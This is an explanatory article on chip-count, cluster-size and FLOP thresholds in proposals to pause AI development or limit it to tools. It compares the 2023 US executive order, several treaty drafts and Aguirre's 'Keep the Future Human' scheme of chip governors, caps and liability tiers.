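# Chip-count and cluster-size thresholds in proposals to halt AI development or restrict it to tools

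## What the thresholds measure and what kinds of rule they trigger

Several research groups and campaigners have published plans to halt the development of advanced AI, or to allow only AI that works as a tool. Some of these plans apply rules once computing hardware reaches a stated threshold, measured by the number of chips or their combined computing speed. The lowest threshold is 8 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train most AI models). The highest corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, a chip that NVIDIA makes for AI data centres. The consequences of crossing a threshold range from having to report to a government to breaking an international ban.

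### Why the plans turn to hardware

A halt proposal aims to stop AI from growing more capable until people know how to proceed safely. One example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would postpone, possibly for decades, the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Existing models would stay in use.

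A tool-AI proposal restricts AI by type of system, permitting AI that is narrow, passive or limited enough to stay under human direction and ruling out general autonomous agents. In practice, such proposals overlap a good deal with proposals for a halt. Scher and colleagues would exempt self-driving cars and other single-purpose systems from their halt, and restricting AI to tools requires stopping people from training general autonomous agents.

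Both also have the same timing problem. A regulator needs to act before a developer has trained a dangerous model, because a trained model is hard to contain. One copy runs on fairly little hardware, and thieves can steal the file. But the abilities the regulator cares about appear only once the model exists. Scher and colleagues write that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped well above chance once training reached about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. That may be right, but the all-or-nothing result is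 often the one that matters, such as whether a car crashes.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, can be used to forecast how capable the model is at that point. This loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a limit based on loss alone would miss any capabilities gained in that stage.

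Chips are available for inspection much earlier. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, place infrastructure planning 3 to 12 months before training begins. The general case for regulating at that stage comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, who point to four properties of AI hardware:

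- Large installations are detectable, since they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.
- Whoever holds a chip can exclude other people from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm.
- Hardware is quantifiable, most simply because "chips can be counted".
- The supply chain is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds.

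These properties hold best for big installations. Eight H100s draw at most 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles, so satellites will not detect them. A rule with a threshold this low has to rely on chip purchase records or informants. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of regulation, mainly to protect privacy, so their argument only partly supports a plan with a very low threshold.

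Thresholds of any size have other weaknesses. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) warn that control over large amounts of computing power invites abuse by governments and companies. They also note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than any human, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. This partly helps a tool-AI plan, because a limit aimed at giant general models would allow such a tool. But the limit would also allow a narrow model of that size built to do harm.

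Algorithms also become more efficient, so developers can train a model of given ability with less computation over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation required falls to a third each year. At that rate, a threshold that was right at signing would have to drop to a ninth of its size within two years to hold capabilities where they were. This is why their agreement restricts research as well as hardware.

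### Total computation and speed

The plans use two units with nearly identical names. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the arithmetic steps in a whole training run, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures how fast a chip or group of chips can calculate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. By the same analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. A training cap limits the total FLOP used in a run. A cluster threshold, the hardware size at which a rule begins to apply, is based on the FLOP/s the hardware can reach, whether or not anyone uses it.

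*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example using NVIDIA's A100, the chip that preceded the H100. The A100 performs up to 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. At that rate, one chip completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds).

No chip runs flat out for a week. It waits for data to arrive from memory, and it waits for other calculations to finish first. Erben and colleagues put the share of peak speed that language-model training achieves, its utilisation, at between 20% and 60%. The full formula is therefore:

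total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

At 40% utilisation, the A100's week yields about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power, and many of the plans use H100-equivalents instead. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, or 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. An A100 counts as roughly a third of one. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, which is about 7,900 H100-equivalents.

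The words "16-bit" matter because a chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. The 16-bit format stores each number in sixteen binary digits and the 8-bit format in eight. The shorter numbers are less exact, but an H100 can do about twice as many calculations per second with them (1,979 trillion, compared with 989 trillion in 16-bit). Developers have usually trained in 16-bit because its calculations are more stable, though some now train in 8-bit.

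NVIDIA's specification page lists speeds of 1,979 trillion for 16-bit and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit, twice the figures just given. The listed speeds assume sparsity, a technique in which software sets half of a model's parameters to zero in a fixed pattern and the chip skips them. According to a footnote in an earlier NVIDIA datasheet (2024), speeds without sparsity are half those listed. So 1,979 trillion is both the 16-bit speed with sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it.

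A threshold written in FLOP/s needs to name a number format, because a chip's speed depends on the format. An H100 is rated at about 989 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit and 1,979 in 8-bit, so a legal limit of 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would allow about 500 H100s if counted in 16-bit but only about 250 if counted in 8-bit. Multiplying speed by the number of bits removes most of the ambiguity, since 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both come to roughly 15,800.

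Even a well-drafted definition of an H100-equivalent is approximate. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* objects that FLOP/s measures a theoretical maximum and becomes less useful for comparing chips as their designs diverge. Two chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data with neighbouring chips. These differences hardly matter for thresholds that are thousands of chips apart, but they could matter a lot to someone whose chip count is just below a low threshold.

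### What makes chips a cluster

A rule based on chip counts must also specify which chips to count together. A cloud company may own a million GPUs on four continents, and a thousand gamers may own a thousand GPUs between them, but neither set is one machine in the ordinary sense. Sastry and colleagues define a cluster as any amount of computing power that one can view as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. This definition is sensible, but an inspector can't check whether a set of chips meets it.

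Drafters have three more practical tests for which chips to count together. The location test counts chips in the same building. It is the easiest to apply but also the easiest to evade, because a developer can rent a second building. The bandwidth test looks at how fast chips can pass data to each other. This is closer to what matters technically, because chips exchange intermediate results constantly during training. H100s in one server do so at up to 900 gigabytes per second, and over a slow link they would be idle most of the time. The shared-work test counts chips together if they are running parts of one job, wherever they are. It covers a developer who splits a training run between sites, but inspectors need some view of what the chips are doing to apply it. Under MIRI's legal definition, meeting any one of the three tests is enough.

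Running a finished model puts less strain on these links than training one, and Erben and colleagues observe that operators can spread that work efficiently over smaller, scattered sites. A company that serves a chatbot to customers could therefore split its hardware into clusters below the threshold and lose less efficiency than a company training a new one. But a company that keeps its chips together is subject to the threshold even if it never trains a model. Heim and Koessler likewise note that possessing the hardware is enough to trigger a cluster rule.

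### How a limit on speed supports a limit on the total

A training cap works only if someone finds out about the training, and a developer can under-report a run or never mention it. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters and their owners to catch hidden runs, since only those owners could have done the training.

A limit on cluster size can slow down a developer who tries to break a training cap, but it cannot make breaking the cap impossible. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula gives about 2,900 H100s as the number needed to reach that total in 100 days at 40% utilisation. With a tenth as many, the same run takes 1,000 days. Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues think it unlikely that any will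 exceed a year. Better chips and methods would overtake a three-year run before it finished, and the operator would have to keep it secret throughout.

This works less well when the developer starts from an existing model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. A small amount of additional training in step-by-step reasoning put o1 far ahead on hard science and mathematics questions, whereas spending the same computation on more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. Someone with a strong existing model and a modest cluster may therefore get much further than a FLOP count would indicate. This is a serious problem for any plan that leaves today's models in circulation.

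### Four kinds of rule

What happens at a threshold depends on the type of rule attached to it.

Registration rules require owners to report hardware or training to an authority, but owners do not need permission to continue. The 2023 US executive order on AI set such a rule for very large clusters.

A licence is permission that the owner must hold before operating, and the authority can refuse it or attach conditions. For example, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), the US Commerce Department issued an export rule in November 2026, due to take effect 90 days later, that requires licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Those licences cover shipments, while the licences in proposals to restrict AI would cover running a data centre or training a model.

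Under a declared-facility rule, hardware above a given size may exist only at sites that the owner has reported and an authority monitors. Scher and colleagues propose such a rule for large concentrations of chips. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, and the chips could keep running existing models. An undeclared cluster above the threshold would break the rule even if it were switched off.

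A prohibition is a ban that applies even to those who register or hold an ordinary licence. The same agreement prohibits training runs above an upper limit in FLOP.

A threshold of 400 H100s would affect a university that owns 500 differently under each of four rules. Under a registration rule, the university would fill in a form. Under a licensing rule, it would have to wait for approval, which might be refused. A declared-facility rule might oblige it to move the chips to a site where inspectors can watch them, and a prohibition on clusters of that size would make it give up at least a hundred chips.

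Heim and Koessler argue that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. They consider computation a crude proxy for risk, so they think a threshold should mostly act as a filter that picks out models for closer examination. Halt proposals do not always follow this advice. Scher and colleagues agree that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, but they conclude that the limits should be low, because they expect setting them too high to do far more harm than catching harmless projects. Heim and Koessler were designing a filter for ordinary regulation, where a developer whose model is wrongly caught faces some paperwork and testing. Their advice is much less persuasive if missing a dangerous model could end in extinction, though a low limit would still take chips from a university doing harmless work.

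A single plan can also combine several of these rules. In MIRI's agreement, small training runs need no approval, medium ones need approval and monitoring, and large ones are illegal. The declared-facility rule has its own threshold, measured in chips instead of FLOP, and mandatory reporting is one way governments would find the chips.

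## The US reporting threshold of 2023 and treaty drafts without a chip number

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which included a reporting rule for very large computing clusters. Under the text printed in the Federal Register (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". Owners had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and computing power, but the rule did not ban anything. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but people who write stricter plans still refer to it, including Anthony Aguirre, who uses it as a precedent in *Keep the Future Human*.

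### How the order defined a large cluster

The order left the technical definition to the Commerce Department, which was to update it regularly. Until Commerce issued a definition, an interim test applied. A cluster was reportable if its machines sat in a single data centre, were connected by a network of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The connection could be indirect, so if machine A connected to B and B connected to C, all three counted. A hundred gigabits is 12.5 gigabytes, about a seventieth of what H100s inside one server can exchange each second, so any site built for large training runs would have easily met the network condition.

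Reaching 10²⁰ FLOP/s takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit, but about 50,500 in 8-bit. The order did not specify a number format, and it counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones. An owner of 60,000 H100s could therefore have argued that they were above or below the threshold, since "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster format and "for training AI" suggests 16-bit, which most developers then used.

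Companies separately had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the hardware threshold reaches 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, and about 29,000 H100s reach it in 100 days. A developer could therefore have trained a reportable model on a cluster less than a third of reportable size. The developer would still have had to tell Commerce, because the duty covered planned training too, but if it had failed to do so, Commerce would have had no hardware record to check against.

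The order called for regulations requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that could help with cyberattacks. The interim test for these customers was weaker because it required both 10²⁶ operations and a cluster at the 10²⁰ threshold. A foreign customer who rented 29,000 H100s for 100 days would have reached the number of operations but not the cluster threshold.

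Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note for the law firm Fenwick, raises a different problem, which is that the order counted only machines in one data centre while developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, used the same speed and network figures without the single-site condition.

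### "Advanced hardware" in Miotti and Wasil's treaty

A month after the order, Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, published a full treaty text, written with the policy researcher Akash Wasil. It would ban a great deal and is vaguer than the order about hardware. (Miotti's later work at ControlAI, a campaign group, does include a figure, a licence for data centres above about 100 H100s.)

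The treaty sets two limits on training computation, a "Danger Threshold" starting at 10²¹ FLOP and a "Moratorium Threshold" starting at 10²⁴ FLOP. States would prohibit everyone, including their own armed forces, from developing, possessing or using systems above the higher limit. Developers of systems between the two limits would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and risk assessments. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation they use.

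"Advanced hardware" means powerful chips that "can be used to build artificial intelligence systems above the Danger Threshold", which is the lower limit. States would report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of these chips and accept verification at the sites they declare.

This definition doesn't set a chip count. It has no time limit, and 10²¹ FLOP is a small amount: one H100 at 40% utilisation reaches it in 29 days, and one A100 in about three months. Almost any AI chip therefore qualifies by itself, and only the words "large concentrations" distinguish a data centre from a desktop. The draft never defines them, as a commenter pointed out when it appeared. A generous reader could derive a figure from the Moratorium Threshold, which about 290 H100s would reach in 100 days. Miotti does not do this, so a government would have to guess whether to include a university's 200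 chips in its declaration.

The treaty also has a problem with units, because it counts only 32-bit operations, while developers mostly train in 16-bit. Under a literal reading, a 16-bit run would add very little to either total. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this, but they included no rule for converting between the two formats.

Miotti and Wasil had argued in a policy paper from the previous month, *Taking control* (2023), that governments can monitor advanced AI because only a few major data centres are powerful enough to develop it. That was fair for a model like GPT-4, reportedly trained on 25,000 A100s, but it holds much less well for a limit that 290 H100s can reach.

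The draft treaty sets the starting values of both thresholds. After that, states would hold a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, and a new international agency would be responsible for adjusting both thresholds. The agency would not exist when the treaty took effect, since the parties promise only to negotiate its creation in good faith. The draft doesn't specify whether the conference or the agency prevails if they disagree. Any change to the Danger Threshold would automatically change which chips count as advanced hardware.

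### The exempt international project

Miotti and Wasil's wider plan includes a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would enforce the cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, describes MAGIC as the only institution that could develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty text does not mention MAGIC, but it has the new agency research highly powerful systems and allows the moratorium to end if the agency finds compelling evidence that it can build superintelligence safely.

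One critic of the draft called exempting MAGIC, the international body, from the cap a very bad idea. The critic argued that a cap is justified because nobody, whether an international body, OpenAI or the US military, knows how to build such systems safely. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and if it is high enough to leave doubt, MAGIC should not exceed it either. The critic also thought that people can accept a rule with no exceptions, but that few governments will accept that a more responsible group may build what they may not.

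A defender could reply that danger depends on care as well as scale. A single project with no rivals can stop whenever a result looks worrying, which is hard for a company in a race. This is a decent answer if trouble comes with warning signs, but it does little to reassure someone who fears that the first uncontrollable system will also be the last, and that fear is the main reason to want a moratorium. Scholefield and colleagues mention a more practical argument, that joint research would attract technical talent to the institutions overseeing an agreement, though their own treaty has no exemption.

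Any hardware rule would also have to let an exempt project run one cluster far above the size limit for everyone else. Whoever seized that cluster would have no legal competitor.

### Proposals that leave hardware to regulators

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty that would let developers train general models above a limit only if they can guarantee safety. A model is above the limit if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is likely to be more capable than GPT-4. A later version (PauseAI, 2025) replaces the GPT-4 comparison with a score of 86%, about what GPT-4 scored, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The proposal does not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

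PauseAI lists GPU tracking, energy monitoring and data centre inspections among the ways to catch forbidden training runs, but gives no number of chips at which these measures begin. The omission matters because the proposal also requires an international agency to approve new training runs above a much lower size, for which PauseAI's example is 1 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training a model of that size takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or three and a half days on a single H100. Inspectors who visit data centres would not find such a run. PauseAI expects that people may one day train superintelligent models for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware, and suggests limiting both the publication of training algorithms and progress in chips.

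*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), the "Pause Button" paper, describes how governments could build a pause into hardware and supply chains. PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma is a co-author. The paper mentions 10²⁰ FLOP/s for clusters and 10²⁵ FLOP for training as figures that regulatory proposals often cite, but gives no chip count or maximum cluster size of its own.

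A limit on how many chips can communicate, or how fast, might help enforce a cap on computation. A regulator could require chips that count their own operations and shut down at the cap, but a developer could evade this by splitting one large run into many smaller ones. A communication limit, set by regulators, would make the smaller runs harder to combine. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that such a limit would work for long, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed.

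Al Ramiah and colleagues give a more specific method for updating a training threshold. An expert panel would track broad tests of ability and adjust the limit when a model reached a given score with less computation than the previous best. If a score that once took 10²⁵ FLOP now took half as much, for example, the panel would have grounds for halving the limit. The researchers want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and they leave open which tests to use.

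Scholefield and colleagues delegate the most. Their "conditional" treaty contains no figure in FLOP or chips. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the training threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. Developers above it would face audits, and governments would pause any model whose risk the institutes judged unacceptable. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used, and governments would track chip sales and transfers, but the treaty states no minimum size for these hardware duties. The treaty needs China's participation to work, and when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official safety institute, although five institutions together did similar work.

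### Whether the number belongs in the text

The main reason to leave the number to a technical body is that it goes out of date quickly. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later. Heim and Koessler have suggested revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, and a treaty that needs ratification for each amendment couldn't be revised that often. The European Union has dealt with this by letting the European Commission change the AI Act's thresholds through delegated acts, which don't need a new law.

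Experts also disagree about how much compute should trigger international rules. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, so choosing any one figure for a treaty invites dispute.

Gladstone AI's 2024 report on AI risk for the US State Department contained numerical thresholds for licensing AI training, which a commentator criticised as proposals. Gladstone replied that it recommended none of the numbers and had included them only as examples of how to calculate licensing levels that fit together. It said the field was moving so fast that a concrete figure might be out of date within the months people would need to digest the report. The commentator accepted the correction but expected readers to treat the numbers as a proposal anyway, and advised choosing examples one would be willing to adopt.

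*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) includes a table of thresholds that lists the Pause Button paper's 10²⁵ FLOP as a strict limit above which training is prohibited. In the Pause Button paper itself, the number comes from someone else, and crossing it brings only closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the team may have intended a prohibition all along.

The argument against leaving the chip number blank is that states and firms cannot judge what they are agreeing to, and Koopmanschap and Barten's findings show how much depends on that number. Satellites can identify a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws some 10 megawatts, by its cooling equipment, though this figure rests on one open study and assumes that nobody is hiding the site. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100, everything fits in a 12-metre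 container. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, against 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These counts include data centres of every kind, so the number with AI chips is smaller. Even so, a government that signs without a number doesn't know whether it has agreed to inspections at hundreds of sites or at many thousands, and a company ordering 500 H100s can't tell whether it will be allowed to keep them.

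A government with many chips would probably respond by demanding a veto over the technical body, and the quick revisions would then be lost.

The speed argument justifies making the number easy to change, but not leaving it out at the start. The US order set an interim figure that applied until Commerce replaced it. Miotti's treaty does the same for training, but neither it nor the later drafts do so for chips. A treaty could also include a floor below which the technical body could not lower the cluster threshold without the parties' consent. Governments would then know the strictest threshold the body could impose on its own, but the floor would hinder its response if better algorithms made smaller clusters dangerous.

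## Keep the Future Human: extra checks at about 1,000 H100s and a cap near 100,000

In March 2025 the physicist Anthony Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay against building AI to replace people. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The institute hosts the essay, but the opinions in it are his own. Aguirre proposes numbers for the hardware threshold, which the treaty drafts left blank. Owners of a cluster as fast as about 1,000 H100s would need continuing permission to use it, and nobody could run a model at a speed that requires more than about 100,000 H100s.

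Aguirre objects to AI that combines three properties defined in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks in the real world with little human oversight, strong generality if it does many things it wasn't specifically trained for, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best. Many useful systems have only one of these properties. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives, AlphaFold performs at expert level only on proteins, and GPT-4 is general but, by Aguirre's rating, neither expert nor autonomous. He would keep such systems as tools, but wants developers to avoid combining all three properties, which he calls AGI (usually short for artificial general intelligence), until they can show that they control the result.

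Aguirre admits in the chapter *How to not build AGI* that a cap on computation can't draw that line. He thinks a cap is unlikely to stop AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap is quite low. For AGI, he relies on liability law and safety regulation. The caps are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, which may be why they are so much higher than the thresholds in plans that rely mainly on hardware limits.

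### From a US pause to an international cap

Aguirre gives an example of how governments could introduce the thresholds. The US government first asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request goes to companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. (TSMC makes H100s in Taiwan, so the last group is smaller than Aguirre probably intends.) The US government also tells other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't take similar steps.

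"Keep the Future Human" proposes that the US government add two lower thresholds within about a year. Companies would have to register every training run expected to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the 2023 executive order. Chip makers would have to build controls into their hardware, and any cluster with high-speed connections that can reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor". This amounts to licensing, since the governor can refuse. Whoever has custody of the hardware would report its total computation to the agency that keeps the register, so an unregistered run should show up as unaccounted-for computation. Aguirre doesn't define "high-speed", whereas the 2023 order specified a connection speed.

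The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Members impose the same requirements on their own chip makers and restrict exports to countries that stay out. In the last stage, chips report their use directly to the new agency, and the limits it agrees with its members become legally binding. Training above 10²⁷ FLOP and inference (running a finished model) above 10²⁰ FLOP/s are then prohibited.

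The opening pause covers only training. In the main chapter, Aguirre asks every country that hosts AI systems to impose both caps, but his example doesn't limit inference until the last stage. Before then, a developer with a finished model could run it at any speed the governor allowed.

The main chapter also proposes requiring developers to report the total computation used to train and run any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At first they would submit honest estimates every quarter. Eventually each model output would carry a cryptographic certificate of the computation behind it.

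### How a chip would ask for permission

The governor's power depends on features inside the chips. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key that signs its messages, so the governor can tell which chip sent them. Aguirre points out that similar controls are common. Apple can lock a stolen device remotely, and IBM sells servers with spare capacity that it unlocks on demand. He thinks AI chips already have the hardware for a first version, and that manufacturers could add many of the controls through software updates, although a robust version would need new chips.

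To find out where a chip is, a station sends it a message and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must make a round trip, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is less than 150 kilometres away. Several stations together can narrow down the position. The chip could then work differently, or not at all, in the wrong country.

Each chip could also carry a list of the chips it may connect to and refuse all other connections. If these lists divided a million chips into closed groups of 900, nobody could join two groups into a bigger cluster without the governor's agreement. Aguirre considers this crucial for limiting large training runs. But the barrier looks weaker in light of the DeepMind research that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite, because separate groups might exchange results through ordinary computers.

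The governor licenses one block of computation at a time, measured in FLOP, hours or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and the chips stop when they have used it up. A block of 10²² FLOP, for instance, would last 1,000 H100s a little under three hours at full speed. With blocks this small, the governor can switch a model off by refusing the next request.

By default, the governor would be the company that sells the chips, often NVIDIA. Aguirre also suggests sharing the role, so that a chip runs only if a set number of governors sign. If three out of five had to sign, no governor could start or stop a run alone, but any three could stop it by refusing to sign.

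The governors would need to see usage data, but not the models or the training data. Aguirre still expects objections about privacy and surveillance, and he concedes that within a single country the system would look much like nationalising computation. He prefers this to governments merging with AI companies and taking over the most powerful software itself. That preference is reasonable, but whoever can withhold permission for safety reasons can also withhold it from a commercial rival or a political opponent, and the essay gives no way to appeal a refusal.

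### Counting the computation behind a model

The effect of a 10²⁷ FLOP cap depends on which computation counts toward it. Developers usually report the computation used to train the model. Aguirre includes much more, using what he calls the compute causal graph. For any output of a model, such as a paragraph of text, the graph contains every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed that output. This includes training the model and preparing the data. If another AI wrote some of the data, the graph also includes the training of that AI, and so on back to the point where a person made a significant change to the input.

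Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, then 2 × 10²⁶ to train a smaller one on the large model's answers, a method called distillation. Each run is below the cap. But Aguirre counts the large model's training toward the smaller model's total, so that total is at least 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the smaller model is illegal. A developer who fine-tunes a model likewise has to add the new computation to the original model's total.

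This closes an obvious loophole, but no way of adding up FLOP will catch gains like o1's over GPT-4o, which took little extra training.

The cut-off for human input is also hard to apply. If an engineer trains twenty trial models and picks the best, the other nineteen don't count, but they apparently do if software picks, because a different result in any of them could have changed the choice. Read literally, the definition also covers the training of any AI that wrote the developer's code. A lab could reduce its official total by having a person edit the code or choose between the trials, without making the model less capable.

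Aguirre leaves the detailed rules to standards bodies, starting with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published guidelines for counting computation, but he considers them less precise than his own proposal and notes that they leave more out.

### What the inference cap limits

Aguirre defines the rate of inference as the computation needed to produce the next output in a series, divided by the time between outputs. If a whole cluster works on one series, this rate is roughly the cluster's speed. The cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the same figure as in the 2023 US order, is then close to a limit on cluster size of about 101,000 H100s.

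Most commercial data centres work on many tasks at once. A company might use 500,000 H100s to hold a million separate conversations. Each answer depends only on the computation in its own conversation, so the company would be far below the cap even with five times the nominal number of chips. But two sites of 60,000 H100s each would exceed the cap if they worked at full speed on a single problem. A team of AI agents that read each other's messages would also seem to count as one system, because a change in one agent's work could alter the final answer.

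By contrast, the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s threshold for the governor's permission is an ordinary cluster threshold. The company with 500,000 chips would need permission to keep computing, but no rule would forbid a site of that size.

The cap is harder to enforce than to define, because a chip's report of how much it has computed doesn't show whether the chips around it were working on the same answer. One method Aguirre mentions is to use the lists of approved connections to confine a model to a closed group of 100,000 H100s, which can't exceed the cap. This would turn the inference cap back into a limit on cluster size, and companies would have to divide up large data centres that only serve customers.

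### Risk tiers and the liability safe harbour

Below the caps, a developer's duties would depend mainly on the system's characteristics. Aguirre sorts systems into five risk tiers, and the middle ones require a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low.

| Tier | System | To train it | To deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No requirement | No requirement |
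| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, a permanent kill switch and other safeguards |
| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP of training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s of inference | Prohibited | Prohibited |

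The wording of the top tier is ambiguous. It covers any model that "also" exceeds a cap, which could mean only models that already have all three properties. The main chapter, however, applies the limit to the computation behind any model's output, so a weather model that took 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train would be illegal even if it were harmless. That is an odd result for a plan that favours tools, although AlphaFold 2 used less than a ten-thousandth of the permitted computation.

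Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. Until regulation arrives, he wants legislators to make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Anyone who creates or operates a system with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay even if nobody proved they were careless. Courts already apply this standard to explosives and wild animals. The liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

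A safe harbour would return developers to ordinary liability, which in the United States depends on fault. Aguirre would grant it to systems that are weak, narrow or passive, and to systems with a guarantee of safety and control, if an agency or an accredited auditor approves the developer's case. Small systems would also qualify, under a threshold at least ten times below the caps, which means at most 10²⁶ FLOP of training and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s of inference (about 10,000 H100s). To claim the safe harbour on the basis of size, a developer would only have to supply credible estimates of these two figures.

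The exemption for size is the weakest part of the plan. A system with all three properties would face ordinary liability as long as training it took little enough computation, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved that fast, developers could match a 10²⁷ FLOP model with 10²⁶ FLOP after about two and a half years. Tier RT-3 would still require approval for such a system, but only once the regulation exists, and the liability rules are meant to cover the years before that. Legislators could reduce the problem by setting the safe harbour far lower, which the words "at least" allow.

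### The reasons for the numbers

Aguirre gives little justification for the exact figures. In a note to the main chapter, he explains that 10²⁷ FLOP was more than any AI system had used in training when he wrote, and that a larger or smaller number might prove right as people learn how capability grows with computation. Each reporting threshold is a hundredth of the corresponding cap. Reporting is meant to supply reliable figures for enforcing the caps and granting safe harbours, so it must begin well below both.

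*Keep the Future Human* describes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s as roughly 1,000 H100s, or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s at a cost of about $5 million, and notes that such a cluster would need several months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. These counts imply that a B200 is ten times as fast as an H100, but at 16-bit precision it is only a little over twice as fast, so the threshold is about 440 B200s. The figure of 100 is roughly right only if the B200 runs in its 4-bit format.

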